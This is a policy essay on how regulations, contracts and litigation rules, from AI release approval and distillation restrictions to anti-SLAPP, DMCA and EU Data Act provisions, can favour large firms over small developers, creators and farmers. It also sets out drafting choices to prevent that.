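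Customers can also ask for more than the law requires. Suppose eight large customers each send a small developer a different safety questionnaire that takes 40 hours to answer. Answering them all would take one employee eight weeks. The customers may also insist on an outside audit and on compensation if the product breaks the law. A large supplier can refuse or offer its standard report, but the small developer needs the sale too much to do either.

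Small developers also face pressure from the companies that supply their models. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model has to accept the supplier's usage rules, and may find it expensive to switch later. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses earlier economic research to explain that these switching costs give a supplier power over customers that already depend on it. If the law changes, the supplier can rewrite its terms to make those customers responsible for risks that only the supplier could fix.

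Industry lobbying could make this worse. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that companies would get lawmakers to shift duties from developers of general-purpose models to firms that use the models in products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines such a rule in a mathematical model. A general-purpose developer first chooses how safe and capable to make its technology, and specialist firms then adapt it. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no rules would, perhaps because the first developer can leave safety to firms legally required to address it. Suitable standards for both kinds of company can make products safer and better than no rules would. These results depend on the model's assumptions and haven't been tested on a real law.

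Such a rule would shift cost and risk from large developers to small ones, and might not make the public any safer. Recent American proposals mostly avoid this kind of rule. A federal draft that circulated in June 2026 did not directly cover most companies that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

### Who decides whether a model may be released?

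There is a strong safety case for requiring approval before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, so nobody can recall them. A fine comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a biological weapon. Officials may also know about threats that they can't explain to a company, and a developer racing its competitors has an incentive to interpret its own test results optimistically.

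However, the same power could favour established companies. If officials took three months to approve a start-up's first model, a start-up with $3 million in the bank and expenses of $500,000 a month would use half its money waiting. A large competitor could keep selling last year's model during the same delay. It could also afford lobbyists and former officials who know what the agency wants to see. If the law set no deadline and no clear standard, the start-up couldn't tell its investors when it would have something to sell.

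Officials' discretion can hurt large companies too. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily stopped the Department of Defense from treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. The ruling was preliminary, and the dispute concerned the military's use of AI rather than the release of a model, but the case shows why a developer might worry about how officials would use a power to approve its products. Few start-ups could afford to sue the Department of Defense as Anthropic did.

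According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. This could leave small developers better off if the statute added published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

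Anthropic's draft goes to the opposite extreme by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it can block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of releasing the model, and Hashim rightly criticises this omission. An independent court would protect an unpopular start-up from officials as well as it would protect Anthropic, but it might be too slow to stop a dangerous release.

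### Can model makers stop others from learning from their models?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model thousands of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples and used them to train Alpaca, a small model based on one of Meta's. They allowed others to use Alpaca only for research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its outputs to develop competing models.

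OpenAI and Anthropic still have terms of this kind. They rely on contracts partly because American copyright law doesn't protect text that has no human author. Section 1201 might not help them either, since it covers only locks on copyrighted works. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so model makers have reason to want a law that binds everyone.

Large developers can make a good case for restricting the use of their models' outputs to train copies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages under 700 per account, so each account could have looked like an ordinary customer's. A model trained on these exchanges may gain some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Copying can also help a foreign developer get around export limits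 on advanced chips, because it takes less computing power to copy a capability than to discover it. And if competitors can cheaply copy a model that cost $1 billion to develop, investors have less reason to pay for the next one.

These arguments are much weaker against a small company that openly pays for a leading model's outputs. Suppose a firm wants a cheap model that sorts invoices. It could buy 50,000 training examples from a leading model at one cent each, for $500, or pay people $2 each to write them, for $100,000. The leading model can sort invoices too, so its maker could say that the firm is building a competitor. The firm would probably give up, because the maker could close the firm's account long before a court decided what "compete" means.

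The companies that impose these terms also trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The legal difference is that customers have accepted a contract with the companies, while most authors whose books were used had not. But a statute against all unauthorised distillation would give model makers a right over the text their models produce, even against people who had accepted no contract. Authors, meanwhile, are still arguing in court about whether they can object to AI companies training on their books.

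A law against fake accounts and organised mass copying would address most of the security concerns without covering the invoice firm. Small developers can also distil from models whose makers permit it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that expressly allows this. Such models usually have published weights, so small developers could lose this option if release rules made publishing weights too risky.

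## Which drafting choices keep a protective law in the hands of the people it protects?

A law's wording determines whether it bans fake accounts or all distillation, and similar drafting choices shaped the disputes over seeds, digital locks and personal data. The table lists nine that a legislature could make.

| Drafting choice | Misuse it mainly blocks | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who may sue | A stronger party enforces the right | Thin, since few laws go this far |
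| Require a link to the harm | A company sues for some other purpose | Good in the American courts that adopted it |
| Bar the suit instead of offering a defence | Exempt people face ruinous lawsuits | Too early to tell |
| Override contracts and other statutes | A contract or a patent bypasses the exemption | Good for direct payments to musicians |
| Permit tools as well as acts | People can't use their exemption | Indirect |
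| Set size thresholds | Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms | Good for cutting costs, but firms can game them |
| Exclude dominant firms from a benefit | The largest firms take most of it | Too early to tell |
| Penalise abusive claims | Companies threaten people who are in the right | Poor so far in the United States |
| Set review dates and collect data | Any of these, but slowly | Mixed |

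### Who may sue, and over what harm

Section 1201 lets "any person injured" sue, so Google and Reddit could sue over text that other people wrote. Congress could have limited the claim to copyright owners. Such a limit is easy to apply because a judge can check who the claimant is at the start. But a company that buys the copyright becomes the owner, so a drafter who wants to keep a right with authors or singers also has to stop them from transferring it.

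The drawback is that weaker people lose a rich ally, such as a record label that would sue on a singer's behalf. Associations could replace some of that support. Under Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 directive against SLAPPs, courts may let unions and other groups support a defendant who agrees.

Another way to limit claimants is to admit only those with a good record, as YouTube does with Content ID, its automatic system for finding copyrighted material. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that YouTube restricts the system to a few thousand vetted users, partly because of the damage that one bad reference file can do. YouTube has reason to be careful, since over 6% of the videos that people tried to remove through its open web form in late 2023 were the subject of abusive requests, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.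 But vetting tends to favour companies with large catalogues, and many other rightsholders who want access can't get it.

Requiring a link to the harm limits what a claimant can sue over. American courts have read section 1201 both with and without this link. The garage door company lost under the first reading, and the maker of World of Warcraft won under the second. Seth Greenstein, the lawyer who represented Static Control against Lexmark, described some lesser-known cases in his testimony to the US Senate, *Are Reforms to Section 1201 Needed and Warranted?* (2020). One court dismissed a claim by Ford because the locks protected only facts in a database, while another applied section 1201 to a system Ticketmaster used to keep ticket sales fair.

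Requiring claimants to show a link gives them more to prove, and proving it is hardest when the harm is hidden. An author can't see whether a developer trained a model on her book, so a law that makes her prove it should also require the developer to tell her when she asks.

### From a defence to a bar on the lawsuit

An exemption can be called a right and still work as a defence, which the person relying on it has to prove. The Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) concerned a home video that YouTube had removed at Universal's request. The court held that the law authorises fair use and doesn't merely excuse it, but accepted that the user has to prove the use was fair. Indian farmers have been in much the same position since the Indian Supreme Court's order on section 39.

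A legislature could change this by forbidding suits against people the exemption covers and requiring the company to produce evidence that a defendant falls outside it before a court makes any order. PepsiCo would then have needed evidence, such as photographs of branded sacks, before the court in Ahmedabad could stop the farmers from growing the potato.

The EU directive provides a partial model for cases about public debate. A journalist or campaigner whom someone sues over a matter of public interest can use it as follows:

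1. She asks the court to dismiss the claim early as manifestly unfounded, and the court must speed up that request.
2. The claimant then has to substantiate the claim so that the court can judge whether it is manifestly unfounded. Either way, the claimant bears the burden of proving that the claim is sound.
3. The court may also make the claimant deposit money to cover the estimated costs of the case.
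4. If the court dismisses the claim early, the claimant can appeal.
5. If the proceedings were abusive, the court can order the claimant to pay all her reasonable legal costs, and can impose a penalty.

The directive would not help a potato farmer, since it protects only people who take part in public debate, but a seed law could use the same procedure. The bigger weakness is the phrase "manifestly unfounded", which the directive doesn't define. Perczel argues that a claim on an unsettled legal question can hardly be manifestly unfounded, so the Forbes case would probably have continued for years even if the directive had covered it. A court can order costs and penalties for abusive proceedings only afterwards, and the definition of abuse also requires unfounded claims. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights body, treats an unfounded claim as only one of several signs of a SLAPP.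 That definition would catch more abusive cases, but also more claims by people with a real grievance.

The Anti-SLAPP Directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) warn in *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* that claimants may file criminal complaints instead, since defamation is also a crime in many member states. They also doubt how much early dismissal will achieve, because courts set a high threshold for it. Some countries have gone further than the directive requires. Lithuania and Slovenia, for example, also protect defendants in purely domestic cases.

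Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) reports that seven had adopted final acts by then. Hungary, where the energy drink makers sued Forbes, had not started. The Dutch draft added only the rule on deposits. Campaigners who count only full compliance found that no member state had achieved it, as the title of Agence Europe's *No EU member state has met transposition deadline for anti-SLAPP directive* indicates. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) reports that the European Commission began proceedings against 14 countries, including Hungary, Germany and Italy, on 15 July.

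An early test of the directive, which lets people in the EU seek compensation at home for abusive lawsuits abroad, is under way in the Netherlands. Greenpeace is suing the American pipeline company Energy Transfer there. But Energy Transfer has a $345 million American verdict against Greenpeace (Drugmand, 2026, *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*). That will make it harder for Greenpeace to show that the American suit was unfounded.

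Putting the burden of proof on the stronger party makes most sense when that party has the information. Under the European Union's Data Act, a company that must share data with other businesses has to show that its terms don't discriminate, because a customer can't see what other customers signed. In a seed case, however, the farmer knows best what he did with his harvest, so a breeder who has to prove the case might fail to stop a commercial seed dealer who calls himself a farmer. A court could reduce that risk by ordering a quick inspection of the farm without stopping the planting.

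### Entitlements that contracts and other statutes can't override

The Data Act also stops a company from enforcing unfair data-access terms that it imposed on another company. The Act lists clauses that are always unfair. It also lists clauses that count as unfair unless the company that wrote them proves otherwise, so the weaker company doesn't have to argue about fairness in general.

However, under the recitals to the Act, a company has imposed a term only if the other side tried to negotiate it and couldn't change it. A repair shop that signs the standard contract without objecting may therefore lose the protection, and small firms rarely object because they expect to be refused. An unwaivable right, such as authors' right under EU law to reports on AI income, doesn't depend on how the weaker party behaved before signing.

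Unwaivable rights cost their holders some freedom. A novelist who needs money now can't sell a future payment for a larger advance.

Like a contract, another statute can make an exemption useless. Patent law did this to American farmers' right to replant the leading soybeans. To prevent this, a drafter could write that no one may enforce "any right under this or any other law" against a farmer who replants seed. Such a clause would have preserved the exemption, but it would also have reduced the reward for developing patented traits. It might also conflict with trade treaties, which a national legislature can't change alone.

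### Tools as well as acts

Greenstein proposed letting people make and supply tools for any repair that the Librarian of Congress has exempted from section 1201. If Congress didn't want to go that far, it could let the Librarian allow such tools. The Librarian would have to allow them when granting the exemption, because otherwise manufacturers would keep their repair monopoly for another three years and could change their locks in the meantime.

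Film studios fear that a repair tool will also unlock films. Greenstein thinks the two kinds of tool are easy to separate for most machines, because a tool that unlocks a Ford control module won't work on a General Motors one, let alone on a Blu-ray disc. The argument fails for games consoles, whose locks also stop piracy, but a drafter could exclude consoles, as the current exemption largely does.

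There is some indirect evidence that Congress could do this safely. In 2014 it voted unanimously to let phone owners ask someone else to unlock their phones so they could change networks. That law covered help from other people rather than tools, but it shows Congress accepted that most owners can't use an exemption alone.

A compromise in Greenstein's testimony would let the Librarian attach conditions to the right to sell independent tools if the manufacturer offers its own tools on fair and reasonable terms. This would give manufacturers a reason to make their tools available, but repairers would have to argue about what "fair" means, as Deere's customers may now have to do.

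### Size thresholds, and keeping the largest firms out

Exempting small firms is the simplest remedy for fixed compliance costs, but a sharp threshold can discourage growth. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, and a duty costs it $300,000 a year once revenue reaches $10 million. The company earns $990,000 on revenue of $9.9 million, but once the duty applies, it needs $12.9 million in revenue to earn the same amount. In France, where many labour duties begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms stay just below that number.

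Large companies can also use small ones to claim exemptions meant for small firms. The Data Act exempts small makers of connected products, such as smart heaters, from having to design them so that users can get their data. The exemption doesn't apply if the maker has a larger partner or parent company, or if another company hired it to make the product. A maker that outgrows the exemption usually has a year to adjust. These rules make it harder for a large company to qualify by splitting itself up on paper, but they also give small firms more to check. And people who buy heaters from exempt companies have a weaker right to their data, so the exemption helps one vulnerable group by giving another less protection.

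A legislature can also exclude the largest firms from a benefit. The Data Act lets the user of a connected car or tractor have its data sent to another company, such as an independent repairer. Under Article 5(3), that company can't be a gatekeeper, a very large platform company that the European Commission has designated under a separate competition law. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are among them. A gatekeeper also can't pay users to request the data for it, or accept data that users obtained under the Act. A repairer that receives the data can't pass it to a gatekeeper either, though it may use a gatekeeper's cloud service to process it.

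Without the exclusion, Google could have offered drivers a free service in exchange for their car data and collected far more than any repair shop. Google can still buy data from a willing car maker, and the recitals expressly permit such voluntary deals. The exclusion therefore denies the largest firms only the power to demand data, which repairers keep.

The restriction also limits drivers' choices. Someone who wants Google's maps to use data from her car can't use the Act to arrange it, even if Google's service is the best. The list also covers only platform companies, so an insurer with 30 million customers could ask its customers to hand over their driving data. The Act has applied only since September 2025, so it is too early to say whether small firms have gained customers from it.

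### Penalties for abusive claims

Under the DMCA, an online platform isn't liable for copyright infringement by its users if, among other things, it quickly removes material when a copyright holder complains. No judge reviews the complaint before the platform removes the material. The user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues. Section 512(f) is meant to prevent abuse by imposing damages on anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes or that a platform removed it by mistake.

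The word "knowingly" has made that penalty weak. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal included it in a list of more than 200 videos it asked YouTube to remove, and YouTube restored it about six weeks later. Universal's guidelines for reviewing videos did not mention fair use. The Ninth Circuit held that a sender must consider fair use before requesting removal, but that an honest belief that the use isn't fair protects the sender from liability, even if the belief is unreasonable. One of the three judges would have ruled for Lenz without a trial, because he thought a sender that hasn't considered fair use is aware that its accusation may be false.

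A case from August 2026 shows how little the sender of a takedown notice has to do. Channel 781, run by volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted clips of city government meetings that the local public access station had filmed. The station had YouTube remove fifteen clips, and YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The station's employee had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. That satisfied the court, although it said it might have reached the opposite conclusion on fair use. EFF, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal. The court also treated the station's alleged wish to censor the journalists as irrelevant, according to Goldman in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*.

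Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who has followed these claims for years, found about 25 rulings between 2017 and early 2019, fewer than half of which examined the substance (Tushnet (2019), *SESSION 3*). Victims occasionally win. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* describes a win by the games company Bungie, where the sender had admitted that he had no authority to issue the notices. Few senders make such admissions, and without direct evidence of what the sender was thinking, a victim has to "stack inference upon inference," as a court explained in a 2025 ruling (quoted in Goldman (2025), *In 512(f), the "F" Stands for "Futility"*).

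Users can also face the penalty. In October 2025 a Florida court held a bookseller liable for a false counter-notice because he had relied on his suppliers' word that the books were lawful. The result may be fair, since he was selling bootlegs, but the court didn't accept his careless belief as a defense, whereas the Massachusetts court excused the station's poor analysis.

Congress could require a sender's belief to be reasonable as well as honest. The main burden would fall on copyright holders who send notices in bulk. Microsoft received requests to remove 254.7 million links from its Bing search engine in the first half of 2026. Spending one minute checking each link for fair use would have taken 4.2 million hours, or about 4,200 people working full time for six months. Most of those links probably led to plain piracy, where a check would achieve little. A stricter duty might therefore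 apply only to short extracts, or to material someone has commented on or edited.

Greenstein suggested a different penalty for section 1201. A claimant who wins can recover its actual damages, and he would give a defendant the same right if the suit against it had no basis in copyright. Static Control had to stop selling its chips for nearly two years before it won its appeal against Lexmark, and it lost millions of dollars. Under the DMCA, a court could have awarded it only its legal fees. The chips cost a few dollars each, and Static Control faced damages of up to $2,500 for every one it sold, so most companies of its size would have given up.

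Reciprocal damages would make a company like Lexmark think harder before suing, but they could also deter the people the law protects. A musician might sue a streaming company for breaking the lock on her recordings, win an order that stops one of its products, and then lose on appeal. If the company lost $5 million in sales, she could owe more than she will ever earn. A legislature could avoid this by limiting damages to claims made in bad faith, or by capping them at a share of the claimant's income. A cap would be easier to apply, since bad faith raises the same problem of proof as section 512(f).

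A claimant shouldn't be able to escape the penalty for an abusive suit by dropping the case. Under Article 8 of the EU directive, a defendant can still seek costs and other remedies after the claimant withdraws. A similar rule in India would have let the Gujarat farmers ask for compensation after PepsiCo withdrew its suits in May 2019. They would still have had to show that the suits were abusive, and the Delhi High Court later found that nobody had proved this.

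### Review dates and data on who uses the law

If a legislature gets a clause wrong, a review date gives the people it harms a chance to have it changed, but this helps them less if they have to make their case again at every review. Hospitals and repair companies, for example, have to defend their exemption from section 1201 every three years. Greenstein would let an exemption continue automatically once the Librarian has approved it twice, unless an opponent shows why it should end. The medical repair exemption, approved in 2021 and 2024, would have qualified. Greenstein expected few objections to an exemption after six years. He was too optimistic about device makers, but his rule would have required them to make the case for ending the exemption.

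A review also needs figures on who uses the law and against whom. The EU directive requires member states to report the number of abusive cases every year, with the types of claimant and defendant, but only where the data are "available". The Commission's first report isn't due until May 2031. Court figures also leave out people who give in to a threatening letter. A better law would make large claimants report how many demands they send and how many people settle.

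Takedown notices show that such figures are useful. Google Search handled over five billion takedown requests in 2025, and TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* traces most of the surge to one automated sender, Link-Busters. Many of the reported links weren't in Google's index at all. Nobody could have learned this from court records. Collecting the data costs large firms little, but the duty to report it should exempt an author who sends three notices a year.

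### Drafting a right to stay out of AI training

The following invented clause gives creators a right to keep their work out of AI training, in language most readers would find clear and generous.

> The owner of the copyright in a work may forbid others to train AI models on it. Anyone injured by a breach may recover $1,000 for each work. It is a defence that the training was for research. Every developer must commission a yearly audit of its training data.

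A large firm could use each of the five routes against creators, researchers or small developers.

1. **The stronger party holds the right.** A publisher takes the copyright through its standard contract. It then sells permission to an AI company over the author's objections, and can even forbid her to train a small model on her own novels.
2. **The exemption is only a defence.** A linguist trains a model on 2,000 novels to study dialects, and the publisher demands $2 million. She would probably win in the end, but her university tells her to delete the model.
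3. **A contract bypasses the right.** A social network's new terms make every user allow the network and its partners to train on posts. Users can now refuse everyone except the company that holds most of their writing.
4. **Fixed costs fall on small firms.** An audit costs $150,000, which is 15% of revenue for a developer with sales of $1 million and 0.00015% for one with sales of $100 billion.
5. **The law serves as a pretext.** The network says it is defending its users' wishes when it sues a small competitor for training on their posts. It continues to train its own model on them.

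A redraft that closes most of these routes is much longer.

A law on AI training could let the person who created a work refuse its use in training by entering the refusal in a free public register, and she would keep this right when she transferred the copyright. She could give a named developer written permission for up to three years, but nobody could make this permission a condition of publishing her work or letting her use a service. Only she, or a non-profit association acting at her request, could sue, and only over training that began after she registered her refusal. Nobody could sue over a model trained for research unless someone sold the model or access to it, and the claimant would have to produce evidence of a sale before the case could proceed. A developer would have to tell any creator who asked whether it had trained on her work, and if its yearly revenue exceeded $50 million,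 counting affiliates, it would also have to have its answers audited. A claimant who sued without reasonable grounds would have to pay the defendant's legal costs, up to a tenth of the claimant's yearly income. The copyright office would have to publish yearly figures on claims and settlements, by type and size of claimant and defendant, and the legislature would have to review the law after five years.

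The publisher can no longer acquire the right, and the network can't sue over other people's posts. The linguist is safe unless someone sells her model. Small developers still have to honour refusals and answer questions, but they don't need an audit. The clause doesn't make breaking a digital lock a separate offence, so nobody needs an exemption for tools. It also doesn't exclude dominant firms by name, since only creators can hold the right.

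The new version also has significant drawbacks. Publishers could no longer license books in bulk if their authors had refused permission. A developer that wanted 50,000 of these books and spent $30 finding and asking each author would spend $1.5 million before paying any of them, and might leave the books out. Authors who wanted the money would then have to withdraw their refusals and hope for another offer. Writers also couldn't sell permission lasting twenty years, even at an excellent price.

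A film with 200 contributors has no single creator, so the law would need another rule about whose refusal counts. If one contributor's refusal could block the use of the film, the other 199 would lose the income. If a majority could consent for everyone, an actor's performance could be used in a model against her wishes.

The research clause is also open to abuse. A large company could pay a university to train a model, then use it internally without selling it. Preventing this would require defining commercial use, which would bring back some of the uncertainty for the linguist. Although clause 2 forbids a publisher to require permission, it could still quietly prefer authors who give it, and a rejected author would struggle to prove that this was the reason.

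### The case against finer drafting

A rule with seven clauses gives lawyers more to argue about than a rule with four sentences. Rebecca Tushnet, a copyright scholar, told the Senate that parties with enough money to litigate every small issue will find ambiguities. She said that even complete immunity for internet companies wouldn't prevent every dispute. Parties that go to court often, which Galanter calls repeat players, would welcome terms such as "reasonable grounds" because they can choose the cases in which courts define those terms. A small developer may avoid something lawful because it can't afford to find out whether an exemption applies.

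This objection is strong against some of the nine choices and weak against others. A judge can see from the documents whether a claimant is the creator or whether a contract lasts longer than three years. Tests of motive, fairness and good faith cost far more to litigate because they need witnesses and internal emails. A short law isn't necessarily safe either. The three words "any person injured" let platforms sue under a law written for copyright owners.

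Critics of detailed drafting often prefer competition law, which can apply to conduct that no legislature foresaw. The case against Deere produced repair tools after eleven years of copyright exemptions had failed to. France's competition authority could fine Apple without deciding whether its privacy rationale was a pretext. A competition authority can also demand internal documents, and it can act without a farmer or an app maker having to risk a lawsuit.

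But competition cases are slow and usually require proof that a company dominates a market. A potato grower who faces an injunction at planting time can't wait for a ruling. A settlement may also expire, as Deere's will in 2036, and a new government may choose different targets. Public enforcement has its own dangers. Kenya's small farmers feared prosecutors and seed inspectors, and most European data protection authorities said in 2020 that they lacked the resources to do their job.

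Drafting can solve some of these problems, but others need public enforcement. Under the redrafted clause, a creator can use the register to prove that she refused AI training, and a court can quickly dismiss a publisher's claim because the publisher has no right to sue. But if publishers were turning away authors who refuse, a single author would have only her own rejection letter as evidence. A competition authority could demand the thousands of manuscripts and contracts needed to reveal the pattern.
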